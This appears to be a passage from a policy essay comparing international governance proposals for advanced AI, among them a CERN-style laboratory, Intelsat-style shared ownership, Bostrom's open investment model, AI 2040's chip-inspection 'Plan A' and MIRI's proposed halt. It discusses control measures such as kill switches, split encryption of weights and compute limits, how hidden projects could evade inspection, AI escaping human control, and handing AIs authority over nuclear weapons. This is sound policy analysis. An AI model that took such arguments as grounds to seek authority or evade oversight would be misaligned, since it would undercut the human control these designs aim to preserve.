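Europe has moved beyond proposals, but only for a pooled laboratory. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does (The Next Web, *CERN for AI may be the EU’s ‘last chance’*, 2024). One result was RAISE, a scheme to give scientists better access to AI. In October 2026 Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and others made the first pledges to support it (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, 2026). The Commission accepts contributions such as computing capacity, data and access to models. The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE could become the research hub of its proposed laboratory. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article in Science|Business,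 says Europe needs a single large research centre and the Commission's initiatives fall far short of that.

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that it is a non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

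That is about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues wanted for the first three years alone. EFAI can't lead by spending more than American companies, so it would have to find something they have missed. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described plans in February for a similar non-profit laboratory, which would do research too early to sell and help its scientists start companies. Its early topics included world models, which learn to predict how an environment will behave. This is a sensible way to use a small budget, though testing whether a promising idea works at full scale usually takes a great deal of computing power.

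EFAI has no monopoly, and nobody has proposed giving it one. If it succeeds, one more group will be able to build advanced AI, and companies that grow out of it could spread the methods further. People who favour diffusion can welcome that, but EFAI is not a step towards the kind of CERN for AI that is meant to end the race.

### Whether the analogy holds

CERN does basic science with little direct military or commercial value, publishes its results, works slowly, and doesn't stop anyone else from building an accelerator. Advanced AI differs in nearly all of these respects, but the differences weaken some of the proposals more than others.

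Openness is part of what makes CERN competent. In 2011 a team in Italy reported that neutrinos sent from CERN had travelled faster than light. Physicists everywhere could examine the claim, a second team repeated the measurement, and within a few months the anomaly turned out to come largely from a badly connected cable. MAGIC would give up most of this outside checking. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that centralising safety research might slow it down, and suggest as an alternative a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. This would be a little like ATLAS and CMS, but it would give spies more places to look. A laboratory that only studies safety could publish most of its work, so it would lose little outside checking. The European blueprint is somewhere in between, because its in-house teams would need secrecy while its outside partners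 would not.

CERN's voting rules are also tolerable because the stakes are low. Thirteen small countries can outvote Germany and France about an accelerator, and nobody's survival depends on the result. The United States and China would be very unlikely to let thirteen small countries decide what a superintelligence should do. They might accept a veto each, but it would then matter a lot whether a veto could halt the project or block a decision to halt it.

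Suppose seven governments supervise a laboratory, and each has an independent 30% chance of recognising that a new model is dangerous. If any one of them can halt the work, the chance of a halt is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. If halting takes a majority, the chance falls to about 13%. A single government supervising alone would have a 30% chance, so adding governments could make the laboratory much safer if each can halt the work, but somewhat less safe if a majority must agree. In the first ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and a rule allowing any member to halt the work would have forced a pause.

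The cautious rule has drawbacks. If each government also has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model, at least one will do so about 52% of the time. A monopoly could tolerate this many false alarms, but a laboratory with competitors would fall behind. The governments' judgements also wouldn't be fully independent, because all seven would get much of their information from the same researchers. Governments check one another best when they want different things. The members of a European laboratory would all want Europe to catch up, so they might all be inclined to overlook the same warning.

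Slowness is a problem for any pooled laboratory that hopes to lead. EFAI will have started work nearly three years after von der Leyen's promise, which is faster than CERN's founders managed but slow for AI. The blueprint reasonably proposes using an existing legal form and giving programme directors the freedom to move quickly. MAGIC is meant to work slowly once it exists, but slow diplomacy would hurt it. If the treaty took five years, as CERN's convention nearly did, companies might already have built the AI it was supposed to prevent. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a few other countries, which oversee most advanced AI development, would therefore start with their own bans and negotiate the treaty afterwards.

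The most damaging difference for MAGIC is that CERN has no monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that CERN controls access to the Large Hadron Collider, but the collider is unique only because it is so expensive. No treaty stopped the United States from starting a larger one in Texas, which Congress cancelled in 1993 to save money. AI is likely to get cheaper, as Hausenloy and colleagues recognise, and they would lower the limit on computation over time. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ operations to about 4 × 10²² after three years to keep the same AI out of reach. The paper quotes an estimate that in 2023 perhaps 30 organisations, and certainly fewer than 100, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. Each cut in the limit would give inspectors more organisations to watch.

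MAGIC cites the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as a precedent for a worldwide ban. Countries gave up very little by obeying the protocol, because manufacturers could switch to substitutes that cooled refrigerators about as well. They would give up much more under MAGIC's treaty, since they would lose the chance to build the most powerful technology in the world and would have to trust the laboratory to share the benefits.

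The Atomic Development Authority, which Ho and colleagues mention as a model for a different kind of institution, is a closer parallel than CERN. The United States proposed it in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, as an international body to control all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would give up their weapons once the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted them to give up the weapons first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Unlike CERN's founders, a country with a lead in AI would face the same question of whether to hand over its best models before or after its rivals accepted inspection.

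A country might also leave MAGIC after ten years and take home researchers who knew how to build the laboratory's AI, despite any agreements they had signed. The remaining members could refuse to sell that country chips, but this would do little to stop it if it made its own. By contrast, CERN could end its work with Russia without making anyone less safe because the departing scientists knew little that CERN had not published.

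One of MAGIC's designers now argues for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). A ban would need much of the same inspection and export control as MAGIC, but governments could agree to it without first deciding who would run the laboratory.

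## Shared ownership: Intelsat and open investment in AI companies

Each member of CERN has one vote, and a country far ahead in AI would be unlikely to join a project on those terms. At Intelsat, the country that paid for most of the system and was its heaviest user had a majority of the votes. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar think a project to build AGI could attract the United States by allocating votes in the same way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AI to companies and let people all over the world buy shares in them. Both plans offer part-ownership to outsiders who might otherwise race against the leader or sabotage it. The part-owners' control would depend on the voting rules and on whether the strongest owner could ignore those rules.

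### How Intelsat divided control

In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to a global system of communications satellites. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, but the United States led in communications satellites and wanted a quick success that would also win friends in developing countries. It also wanted to stop AT&T, which carried nearly all the country's international calls, from building a system that served mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company under government supervision. Telecommunications carriers owned half of it and the public owned the other half, and the President appointed three of its fifteen directors.

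American officials first thought Comsat might make a separate deal with each country. The Europeans instead negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organisation, according to *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (Pelton, 2025). They had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. The Americans made sure that Canada, Australia and Japan also took part, as a counterweight to Europe. The interim agreements that created Intelsat opened for signature on 20 August 1964, only two years after the law that set up Comsat.

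Each member had a quota that fixed its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. Negotiators based the quotas on international telephone traffic, and counting long-distance calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam raised the American figure. The treaty text, the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 61% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, 6.1% each for France and West Germany, 3.75% for Canada, 2.75% for Australia and 2% for Japan. Comsat cast the American votes and managed the system. It drew up the budgets and chose the contractors, but it needed the governing committee's approval for any contract above $500,000.

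If the committee could not agree unanimously, a simple majority decided most questions, so Comsat could win those votes alone. Fourteen listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed the largest member's vote plus 12.5 percentage points. Comsat had 61% of the votes, so it needed 73.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together could supply 8.5 of the other 12.5 points, so at least 4 had to come from Europe. The European members, with 30.5%, could block a decision if they voted together, but not if Britain, France or West Germany sided with the Americans.

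After 60 days without a decision on certain budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points, which was what Canada, Australia and Japan had, so Europe could delay Comsat but not stop it. The other members had only 39% in total, so they could never pass anything against the United States. New members could receive at most 17% of the total, with everyone else's quota shrinking in proportion, which would still leave the United States with a majority of 50.6% (83% of its 61%).

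The committee made most decisions unanimously. The allies may have been content, or they may have seen little point in voting against a member with 61% of the votes. Either way, the system worked. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

### The renegotiation

The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for a better bargain later. The Americans could make the early choices they cared about most, and they got the satellites they wanted, which stayed above one point on the equator and worked with simpler, cheaper ground stations than AT&T's design needed.

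The interim agreement set 1 January 1970 as the target date for permanent rules, but talks began only in 1969 and the new rules took effect in February 1973. The interim rules applied until then, so the United States kept its majority three years longer than planned.

The United States then gave up its majority. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), no member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, whatever its share of the investment. A substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors. Even with 40% of the votes, the United States needed nearly 27 more percentage points, from at least three other governors, to reach two-thirds. If only two other governors joined it in opposing a measure, the rest could still pass it. Comsat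 also had to hand over the management by 1979.

Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted a little over a decade. Domestic and regional satellites competed with it from the 1970s and 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone traffic in the 1990s. With the Cold War over, the United States had less reason to support a global public system. Congress called for Intelsat's full privatisation in the *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2000), and all 144 member governments approved a privatisation plan that November, according to SpaceDaily's *Intelsat Privatization Plan Formally Approved* (2000). On 18 July 2001 Intelsat passed to a holding company in Bermuda, after 37 years as a treaty organisation.

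### The case for Intelsat as a model

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat's structure could suit an AI project better than that of the Manhattan Project or CERN, because they expect the main uses of AGI to be commercial. The Manhattan Project built a weapon and CERN does basic science, while Intelsat sold a service, paid its investors a return and hired private companies to build its satellites. Still, they call the Intelsat model a complement to the other two and don't claim that it is clearly superior.

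They are also impressed that the United States shared control when it could have built the system alone. The United States gained legitimacy abroad, and its allies gained access to the technology and some say in how the system developed. Allies have more to bargain with today, because American AI depends on chips made in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. They might get better terms as a result, but negotiations between more equal parties could also take longer than two years.

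Intelsat's history is good evidence that a powerful country will sometimes accept a small group of partners quickly. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because nobody at Intelsat had to decide whether to halt a project that might escape human control. Owning most of a satellite system also did not let the United States disarm the other owners, and armed forces could build separate satellites for secret messages. An AGI that runs a company's research could probably help plan a war too, which gives the leading country a much stronger reason to keep it for itself.

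A more serious difference is that the United States traded long-term influence for short-term control when it expected its lead to shrink anyway, whereas in an intelligence explosion its lead would grow. MacAskill's draft treaty would replace its interim rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. He and Hadshar want permanent rules to wait until people have had more time to think, with AI's help. But if superintelligence arrived a few months after AGI, the allies could enter the renegotiation asking for a larger share of power from a country that no longer needed their chips or researchers.

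### MacAskill's project

Forethought's January 2026 design has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, because MacAskill hopes to attract China, but it could join later. He admits the list is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but he doubts the United States would accept a more equal arrangement.

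MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, also argue that a wider membership would add less than it seems to. They think that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people adds far more moral variety than moving from that coalition to all eight billion. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader. The figure was 31% in the likely member countries, which is lower but still too high to take democracy in the coalition for granted.

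Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would develop the AI under contract. To get well ahead of everyone else, the project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Members would forbid other training runs above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved them and could check that the resulting AI would do little to automate AI research. The project could adjust this limit, which is a thousand times higher than the one in MAGIC, the proposal for a single worldwide laboratory.

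Countries outside the project that respected the limit and did not attack its members would be "in good standing". They would receive some of the profits, restricted access to the AI, and a promise that members would not use it to violate their sovereignty. Members would shut all other countries out of AI-related trade. China could therefore invest, stay outside in good standing, or continue alone with fewer customers and suppliers. In the last case, the project would have a monopoly only among friendly countries.

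MacAskill believes most of the benefit comes from two features. The first is a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, because being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The second is a limit on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. He suggests looking for whichever politically feasible plan achieves both. Aschenbrenner's Project is meant to provide the first and relies on the American constitution for the second, so MacAskill's version needs to restrain the United States better than its own courts and Congress would.

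### What a 52% holder can decide

The United States would receive 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10%, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares, but companies and individuals who bought shares could not vote.

If governments bought all the shares on sale and every share carried a vote, the United States would have 52% of the votes and the other countries 48%. An ordinary decision needs more than half, so the United States could pass one even if every other country objected, while the others would need American support to pass anything.

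A major decision needs two-thirds of the vote (66.7%), which leaves the United States 14.7 points short. The other founders together have only 15 points, so the United States would need practically all of them unless it also won votes from other investors. According to MacAskill's summary of the plan, two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must also agree. The United States would therefore need five other founders, and any four could stop it. It could still block any proposal by itself.

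The restraint is weaker if companies buy the shares on sale. If they bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52% would give the US 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds. The US would have the same majority before the project sold any of those shares. The rule about six founders would then be the only voting rule protecting the allies, and the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves it out. This may be an oversight, but an allied negotiator should care more about that rule than about a few extra points of equity.

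| Voting arrangement | US share of votes | Can the US pass an ordinary decision alone? | Can it pass a major decision alone? | Can the others overrule it on a major decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | 61% | Yes | No, needs 12.5 points more (8.5 on some matters after 60 days) | No |
| Intelsat, 1973 | At most 40% | No | No | Yes, if at most two other governors side with it |
| AGI project, governments buy all shares on sale | 52% | Yes | No, needs 14.7 points more and five other founders | No |
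| AGI project, companies buy all shares on sale | 67.5% | Yes | Yes under the draft treaty; no if six founders must agree | No |

The allies' influence also depends on which decisions count as major. MacAskill's list includes the choice of company, limits on what the AI may value or obey, deployment, the release of weights, and changes to the treaty. Under these terms, the United States could not openly make the AI loyal to an American president without allied consent. But the list does not mention starting a training run or using a new model for research inside the project. The committee's decisive vote in *AI 2027* is about this kind of internal use.

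MacAskill would also require two-thirds of the votes to adopt a scaling policy, a set of rules for developing more powerful AI safely. The allies could gain a say over internal use if the policy specified in advance which warning signs must stop the work. Otherwise, that judgement would be left to an ordinary vote, which the United States would win.

The same problem affects a small model that MacAskill and Hadshar use to show why coalitions are safer. They suppose that any democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If *n* leaders must cooperate to do it and their inclinations are independent, the chance falls to 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.16% for four leaders and below 0.01% for six founders. But on an ordinary decision the American President needs nobody else, so *n* is 1 and the chance is still 20%. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since authoritarian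 politics can spread from one country to another.

### Keeping the strongest member in

Votes can restrain the United States only while it stays in the project. Once AGI has been created, the United States might take control of the data centres, half of which would be on its territory. MacAskill would therefore give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches, and divide the encrypted weights so that no one could use them unless six founders consented.

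He suggests using Shamir's secret sharing to divide the key that unlocks the weights. Two points determine a straight line, but one point reveals nothing about where the line crosses the vertical axis. A more complicated curve can require six points. If the key is the height at which such a curve crosses that axis, and each of the nine founders holds a different point on the curve, any six can work out the key, but five learn nothing about it.

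The divided key would protect a stored copy of the weights well. But a computer generally has to decrypt the weights to run the AI, so once six founders had agreed to use the model, American data centres would have a working copy. Secure hardware might make that copy hard to extract, though probably not for a government with physical possession of the machines and plenty of time. Kill switches would then matter more than the divided key, and the United States could try to disable them first.

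MacAskill (2026), in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, concedes that the United States might not accept foreign kill switches. He describes a milder suggestion from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. An ally that suspected a takeover could reduce the project's computing power, but the United States would keep its own chips.

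MacAskill argues that joining the project would let the United States share the cost, attract foreign researchers, secure its supply of chips and still control most decisions. Allies could also press it to join by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or build a rival project, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. He thinks these threats would be more believable if governments expected an intelligence explosion, but that American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet, which would make the project less likely.

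Bostrom doubts that the United States would keep such a bargain. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war unless both governments ended it. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut the British off from the technology they had helped to develop, so Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense. Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent, but the Americans gave up their majority when their partners were catching up and the most important choices had already been made.

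Some readers of MacAskill and Hadshar's argument doubt that governments are the right owners. One replied that officials in democracies have never had a chance to seize so much power so quickly. MacAskill has become more hesitant since he first wrote the design. He now gives more weight to the possibilities that the intelligence explosion will be milder and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, both of which would reduce the need for a monopoly.

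### Bostrom's open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, keeps companies in the lead. He presents the model as an option to compare with others and does not firmly endorse it. It has five elements:

- People, funds and governments around the world can buy shares in the companies developing AGI.
- Legal and practical safeguards make it harder for a government to expropriate the companies.
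- The companies adopt stronger internal governance than ordinary large firms, for example with boards that meet more often and have more resources for oversight.
- The companies work under government rules for responsible AI, or in partnership with the government.
- Countries add international agreements to whatever extent is desirable and feasible.

Much of the open investment model already existed in 2025. Anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares in Alphabet, and large investors in friendly countries could often negotiate a stake in a private AI company. The model could have one leading company or several, and Bostrom favors neither, so choosing a company as leader doesn't settle whether AI development should be concentrated. If there were only one leading company, the government could give it tax breaks, keep advanced chips from its competitors and let it buy those competitors.

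If AGI is two years away, the main advantage of open investment is that it can start immediately, without a new institution or an agreement among nine governments. Companies, shareholders and courts already know how corporate ownership works, and countries could negotiate a treaty later. Investors would also provide most of the money, and the heads of AI companies would probably prefer new shareholders to nationalisation.

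Bostrom also thinks the model would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's population from ownership. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. A national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, while worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are very unequal, but the figures support his claim about how the profits would be spread. They are weaker evidence about control, because shareholders don't all have equal voting power.

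In Bostrom's illustration, the company issues shares with 1 vote, 10 votes and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the 1-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the other two kinds. Important parties could receive the 1,000-vote shares as founders. If 99% of the shares carried one vote and 1% carried a thousand, every 100 shares would have 1,099 votes, and the owner of the one powerful share would cast 1,000 of them, or 91%. Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely, but a company could share its profits widely without doing the same with votes.

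### What shareholders could control

Shareholders with enough votes could replace directors and influence which products the company sold. They could also sue in some cases, and foreign governments could regulate the products within their borders. An owner who cared about safety might vote for slower development because a catastrophe would hurt them more than a lost dividend.

Investors could not direct the company from week to week. Bostrom accepts that in a fast intelligence explosion, much would depend on the values and competence of a few people with the authority to act quickly. He therefore expects the company to need unusually close ties with the government, perhaps with officials working inside it. Those officials would know far more about what the company was doing than an investor in Norway or India would.

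Foreign shareholders could also own part of the company without access to its best AI. Bostrom would let any single country hold up to perhaps 20% and would encourage rivals of the United States to invest. But the US government could restrict exports, and it can already cap foreign ownership of defence contractors and limit foreign investors' votes and access to information. China might receive dividends from a company whose AI went to the American armed forces. Bostrom concedes that such a stake would not make rivals give up their own projects today, though it might make them race a little less hard.

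When the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked whether it amounted to letting companies do as they liked. Bostrom replied that a dangerous system would have to get past two vetoes, because the company could decline to build it and the host government could forbid it. In a government-run project, officials alone would decide. Having two vetoes is a real advantage if the company and the government judge independently. The advantage is smaller if officials depend on the company for information, as they do in *AI 2027*, or if the company depends on the government for contracts.

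Another commenter objected that the plan would give an enormous windfall to founders and early investors who had increased the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom answered that society should be reluctant to punish people retroactively for investing under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax very large gains more heavily. He responded to a complaint that executives often use companies for their own ends by saying that officials misuse public offices too. MacAskill and Hadshar raise an objection that is harder to answer, which is that nobody designed corporate governance to control political power, and a chief executive with AGI might ignore the board.

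### If the host government takes the company

They also expect the host government to take over a successful private project anyway. Bostrom regards expropriation as a serious danger because an AGI company might be immensely rich, essential to national security and unpopular for destroying jobs. His proposed safeguards include public pledges, overseas holding companies and wide ownership, so that influential people in many countries would lose money if the government seized the company.

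He thinks American property law would protect investors better than a treaty would. Congress can override a treaty in domestic law by passing a later statute. But the Fifth Amendment requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can enforce it in court. Exceptions, such as the government's cancellation of gold clauses in contracts during the Depression, are rare.

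However, compensation replaces lost money but not lost control. Bostrom's example of a broken treaty illustrates this. In 1868 the United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux, but the army seized the land after prospectors found gold there. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that this was an illegal taking and awarded $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back. Shareholders who had bought into an AI company to influence superintelligence would similarly be offered money in place of the influence they wanted, and a government that expected to automate its whole economy could easily afford to pay them.

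For stronger protection, Bostrom suggests physical measures. The company could keep some data centres and model weights abroad, though every extra site would give spies another target. It could also build data centres that ran only while enough countries kept sending them coded messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six would have to withhold theirs to stop the machines, so no single country could shut the project down, either to extract concessions or to prevent a takeover. This is close to MacAskill's answer to the same danger, and both would need Washington's consent, which is unlikely.

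## Plans that trust no single leader

Shared ownership is meant to restrain a leading project by giving outsiders votes, dividends or an off switch. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, would prefer no leading project. In its recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China delay superintelligence by inspecting each other's chips and data centres, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the best AI.

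Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed to the new scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that private companies would keep training and selling AI. Both governments would hold their companies to the same ceiling on capability and raise it together. The ceiling would rise quickly in the early 2030s, then stop in the middle of the decade at AI about as able as the best human experts. Billions of copies of that AI would work on alignment. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator.

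### Checking chips instead of believing promises

The deal relies on leading AI's need for huge numbers of specialised chips. Few companies design these chips, and few factories, mainly in Taiwan, the United States and China, can make them. The two governments would tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check compliance. They would also search for the chips already sold. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others.

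The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Their owners would move them to licensed sites, where monitoring devices would show each government what the other's chips were doing. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put the expense at perhaps 0.1–1% of each new data centre's cost. The devices are not ready, but Alexander thinks a year or two of work would be enough.

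The plan does not require either government to trust the other. It assumes that China hides the missing 1.5% of chips and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can, and that the United States might do the same. A hidden project would then have one chip for about every 66 that inspectors could see. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. Verification would therefore give the two countries roughly ten years to get what they want from the deal.

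Advances in chips and training methods also limit how long the deal can last. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, inspectors will have too many places to search. That point still looks distant. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on Alexander's blog, secretly training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

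Treaties also break down. Russia suspended the last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, and it expired in 2026. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), a critical review, reports the project's own estimate that its deal has a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be a little over 6% a year, and the deal would have a 27% chance of lasting twenty years.

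Under the plan, companies would have to publish how they train their models, though not the finished weights. Outsiders could then look for secret loyalties, and smaller companies could catch up. But a hidden project could also use what they publish. The AI Futures Project therefore wants regulators to slow the discovery of better methods, because a discovery can't be undone, and wants most progress to come from adding chips.

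Adding chips creates a different danger. Kokotajlo expects that if the deal broke down after several years, countries would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they had when they stopped. The plan addresses this with "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the rival's army. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips rather than lose them. The United States would do the same in Mongolia as Chinese forces moved in, leaving both countries with roughly as much computing power as they had when the race stopped.

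### Where trust returns

Inspectors can find out what a rival is doing, but the two governments still have to agree on whether it is dangerous. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that learns on the job. American regulators are alarmed because they judge a model's safety by studying it before release, and this one would keep changing afterwards. Chinese regulators think it is fine. The President and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The countries in the deal, which the scenario calls the Consortium, generally ban whatever a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, considers unsafe.

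*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique posted online, objects that this is hardly a procedure. Countries usually sign agreements to replace threats with rules, such as those for settling trade disputes at the World Trade Organization. A government that let its rival destroy its most valuable investments would want to know how the two would try to settle disagreements first. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear warning signal because radar can detect missiles, whereas the warning that an AI project had become dangerous might be a disputed report from a panel of experts. And if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain from destroying everyone's chips.

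One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure. He added that even muddling through case by case, with all the research public, would improve on the present. He is probably right, since thousands of outsiders could examine the evidence under the plan, whereas in AI 2027 ten people judge it in secret. But a government deciding whether to sign would also compare the plan with its other options.

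The plan also needs a good American government. Alexander says that the United States is wise in the scenario "by narrative fiat", while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. *Executive summary* (2026), an unofficial guide to the plan, points out that the plan predicts fierce opposition from the leading AI companies but doesn't explore the possibility that the companies win. A reader of the announcement suggested that presidential candidates competing to sound bold about AI might find it simpler to promise to take over the companies, which would lead to something closer to Aschenbrenner's Project.

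Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. Under this plan, the President could act without first getting Xi's agreement, though he would still have to want to slow down.

Governments could also misuse the inspection system. The plan lets companies serve customers without keeping any record, but it limits the computing power for this to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. The limit for AI use with no such promise of privacy is the equivalent of 100 billion H100s. If companies built up to both limits, about one-millionth of the world's AI use would be fully private, in an economy where people relied on AI for nearly everything.

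Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that the checks would catch a government that broke the deal but would not stop one from abusing its powers at home. The AI Futures Project answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) that the American government can already find out what happens in data centres, block a model's release with export controls, or commandeer a company. The inspections would let the public and other countries see what the American government sees. This is a better answer to the charge that the plan gives the government new powers than to the worry about privacy, because officials who now have to demand records from a company would have equipment inside the data centre. The AI Futures Project says the plan would still work if much more AI use were private, but negotiators could easily drop the extra privacy, since neither government needs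 it to check on the other.

The plan's last step is to give AIs final authority over the gravest decisions once everyone is confident that they are aligned, perhaps around 2040. Presidents and party leaders would still run everyday policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. The argument is that people might start a war, cheat or let the deal collapse, and an aligned AI could prevent this. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, notes that the plan's writers seem careful not to call the handover wise. It would require more trust than any other step in these documents, and it might be irreversible. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts Plan A.

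### The charge of selective optimism

Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped the team improve the scenario, called his critique of it "Selective Optimism". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarises Ngo's complaint that because the plan is an optimistic forecast, readers can't tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. For example, Ngo would like the handover to be much slower, and Mowshowitz thinks the authors would too, but many people will remember only that the plan gives AIs control by 2040. Ngo suggested removing the dates.

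The authors accept part of this. In their reply to Krier, they say they wish they had separated description from recommendation more clearly, and they point to a supplement listing their assumptions. They still prefer a scenario to an ordinary policy paper, whose authors can avoid making any claims about the future. Writing the scenario also exposed conflicts between ideas that had each seemed good on their own. Mowshowitz adds that critics would have mocked a scenario without dates.

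The charge applies more to the Consortium's decisions than to the inspections, which require little optimism because their designers expected cheating. The plan assumes that the Consortium will pause at the right level, apply inspections to robots as well as chips, and keep publicly released models bad at AI research, but nothing in the Consortium's structure makes these good decisions likely.

The AI Futures Project expects China to sign because it is behind in AI and would fear falling further behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that a rising power, ahead in batteries, drones and industrial robots, would accept intrusive inspections to avoid a defeat it might not foresee. Others think China would accept equality with the United States but not a deal that preserved an American lead. The AI Futures Project replied that if China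 caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is fair, but it means that whichever country is ahead will need to be persuaded to sign.

The two governments have at least begun to talk. In November 2026, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, as jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence*. Days earlier, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal had warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI that threatened human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. China's official record of Trump and Xi's meeting adds little detail, and a promise of guardrails falls far short of letting a rival inspect data centres.

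### A halt for everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants AI capabilities to stay at their current level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) proposes a halt that might last for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. People could keep using existing AI.

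The agreement sets two limits on the computation used to train a new model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train at all.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors watch the training.
- Below 10²², anyone may train freely.

The upper limit is the same as the one suggested for MAGIC, but here no laboratory is exempt. It is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took about four times the limit.

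Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. A small group could therefore break the rules slightly without getting close to a leading model.

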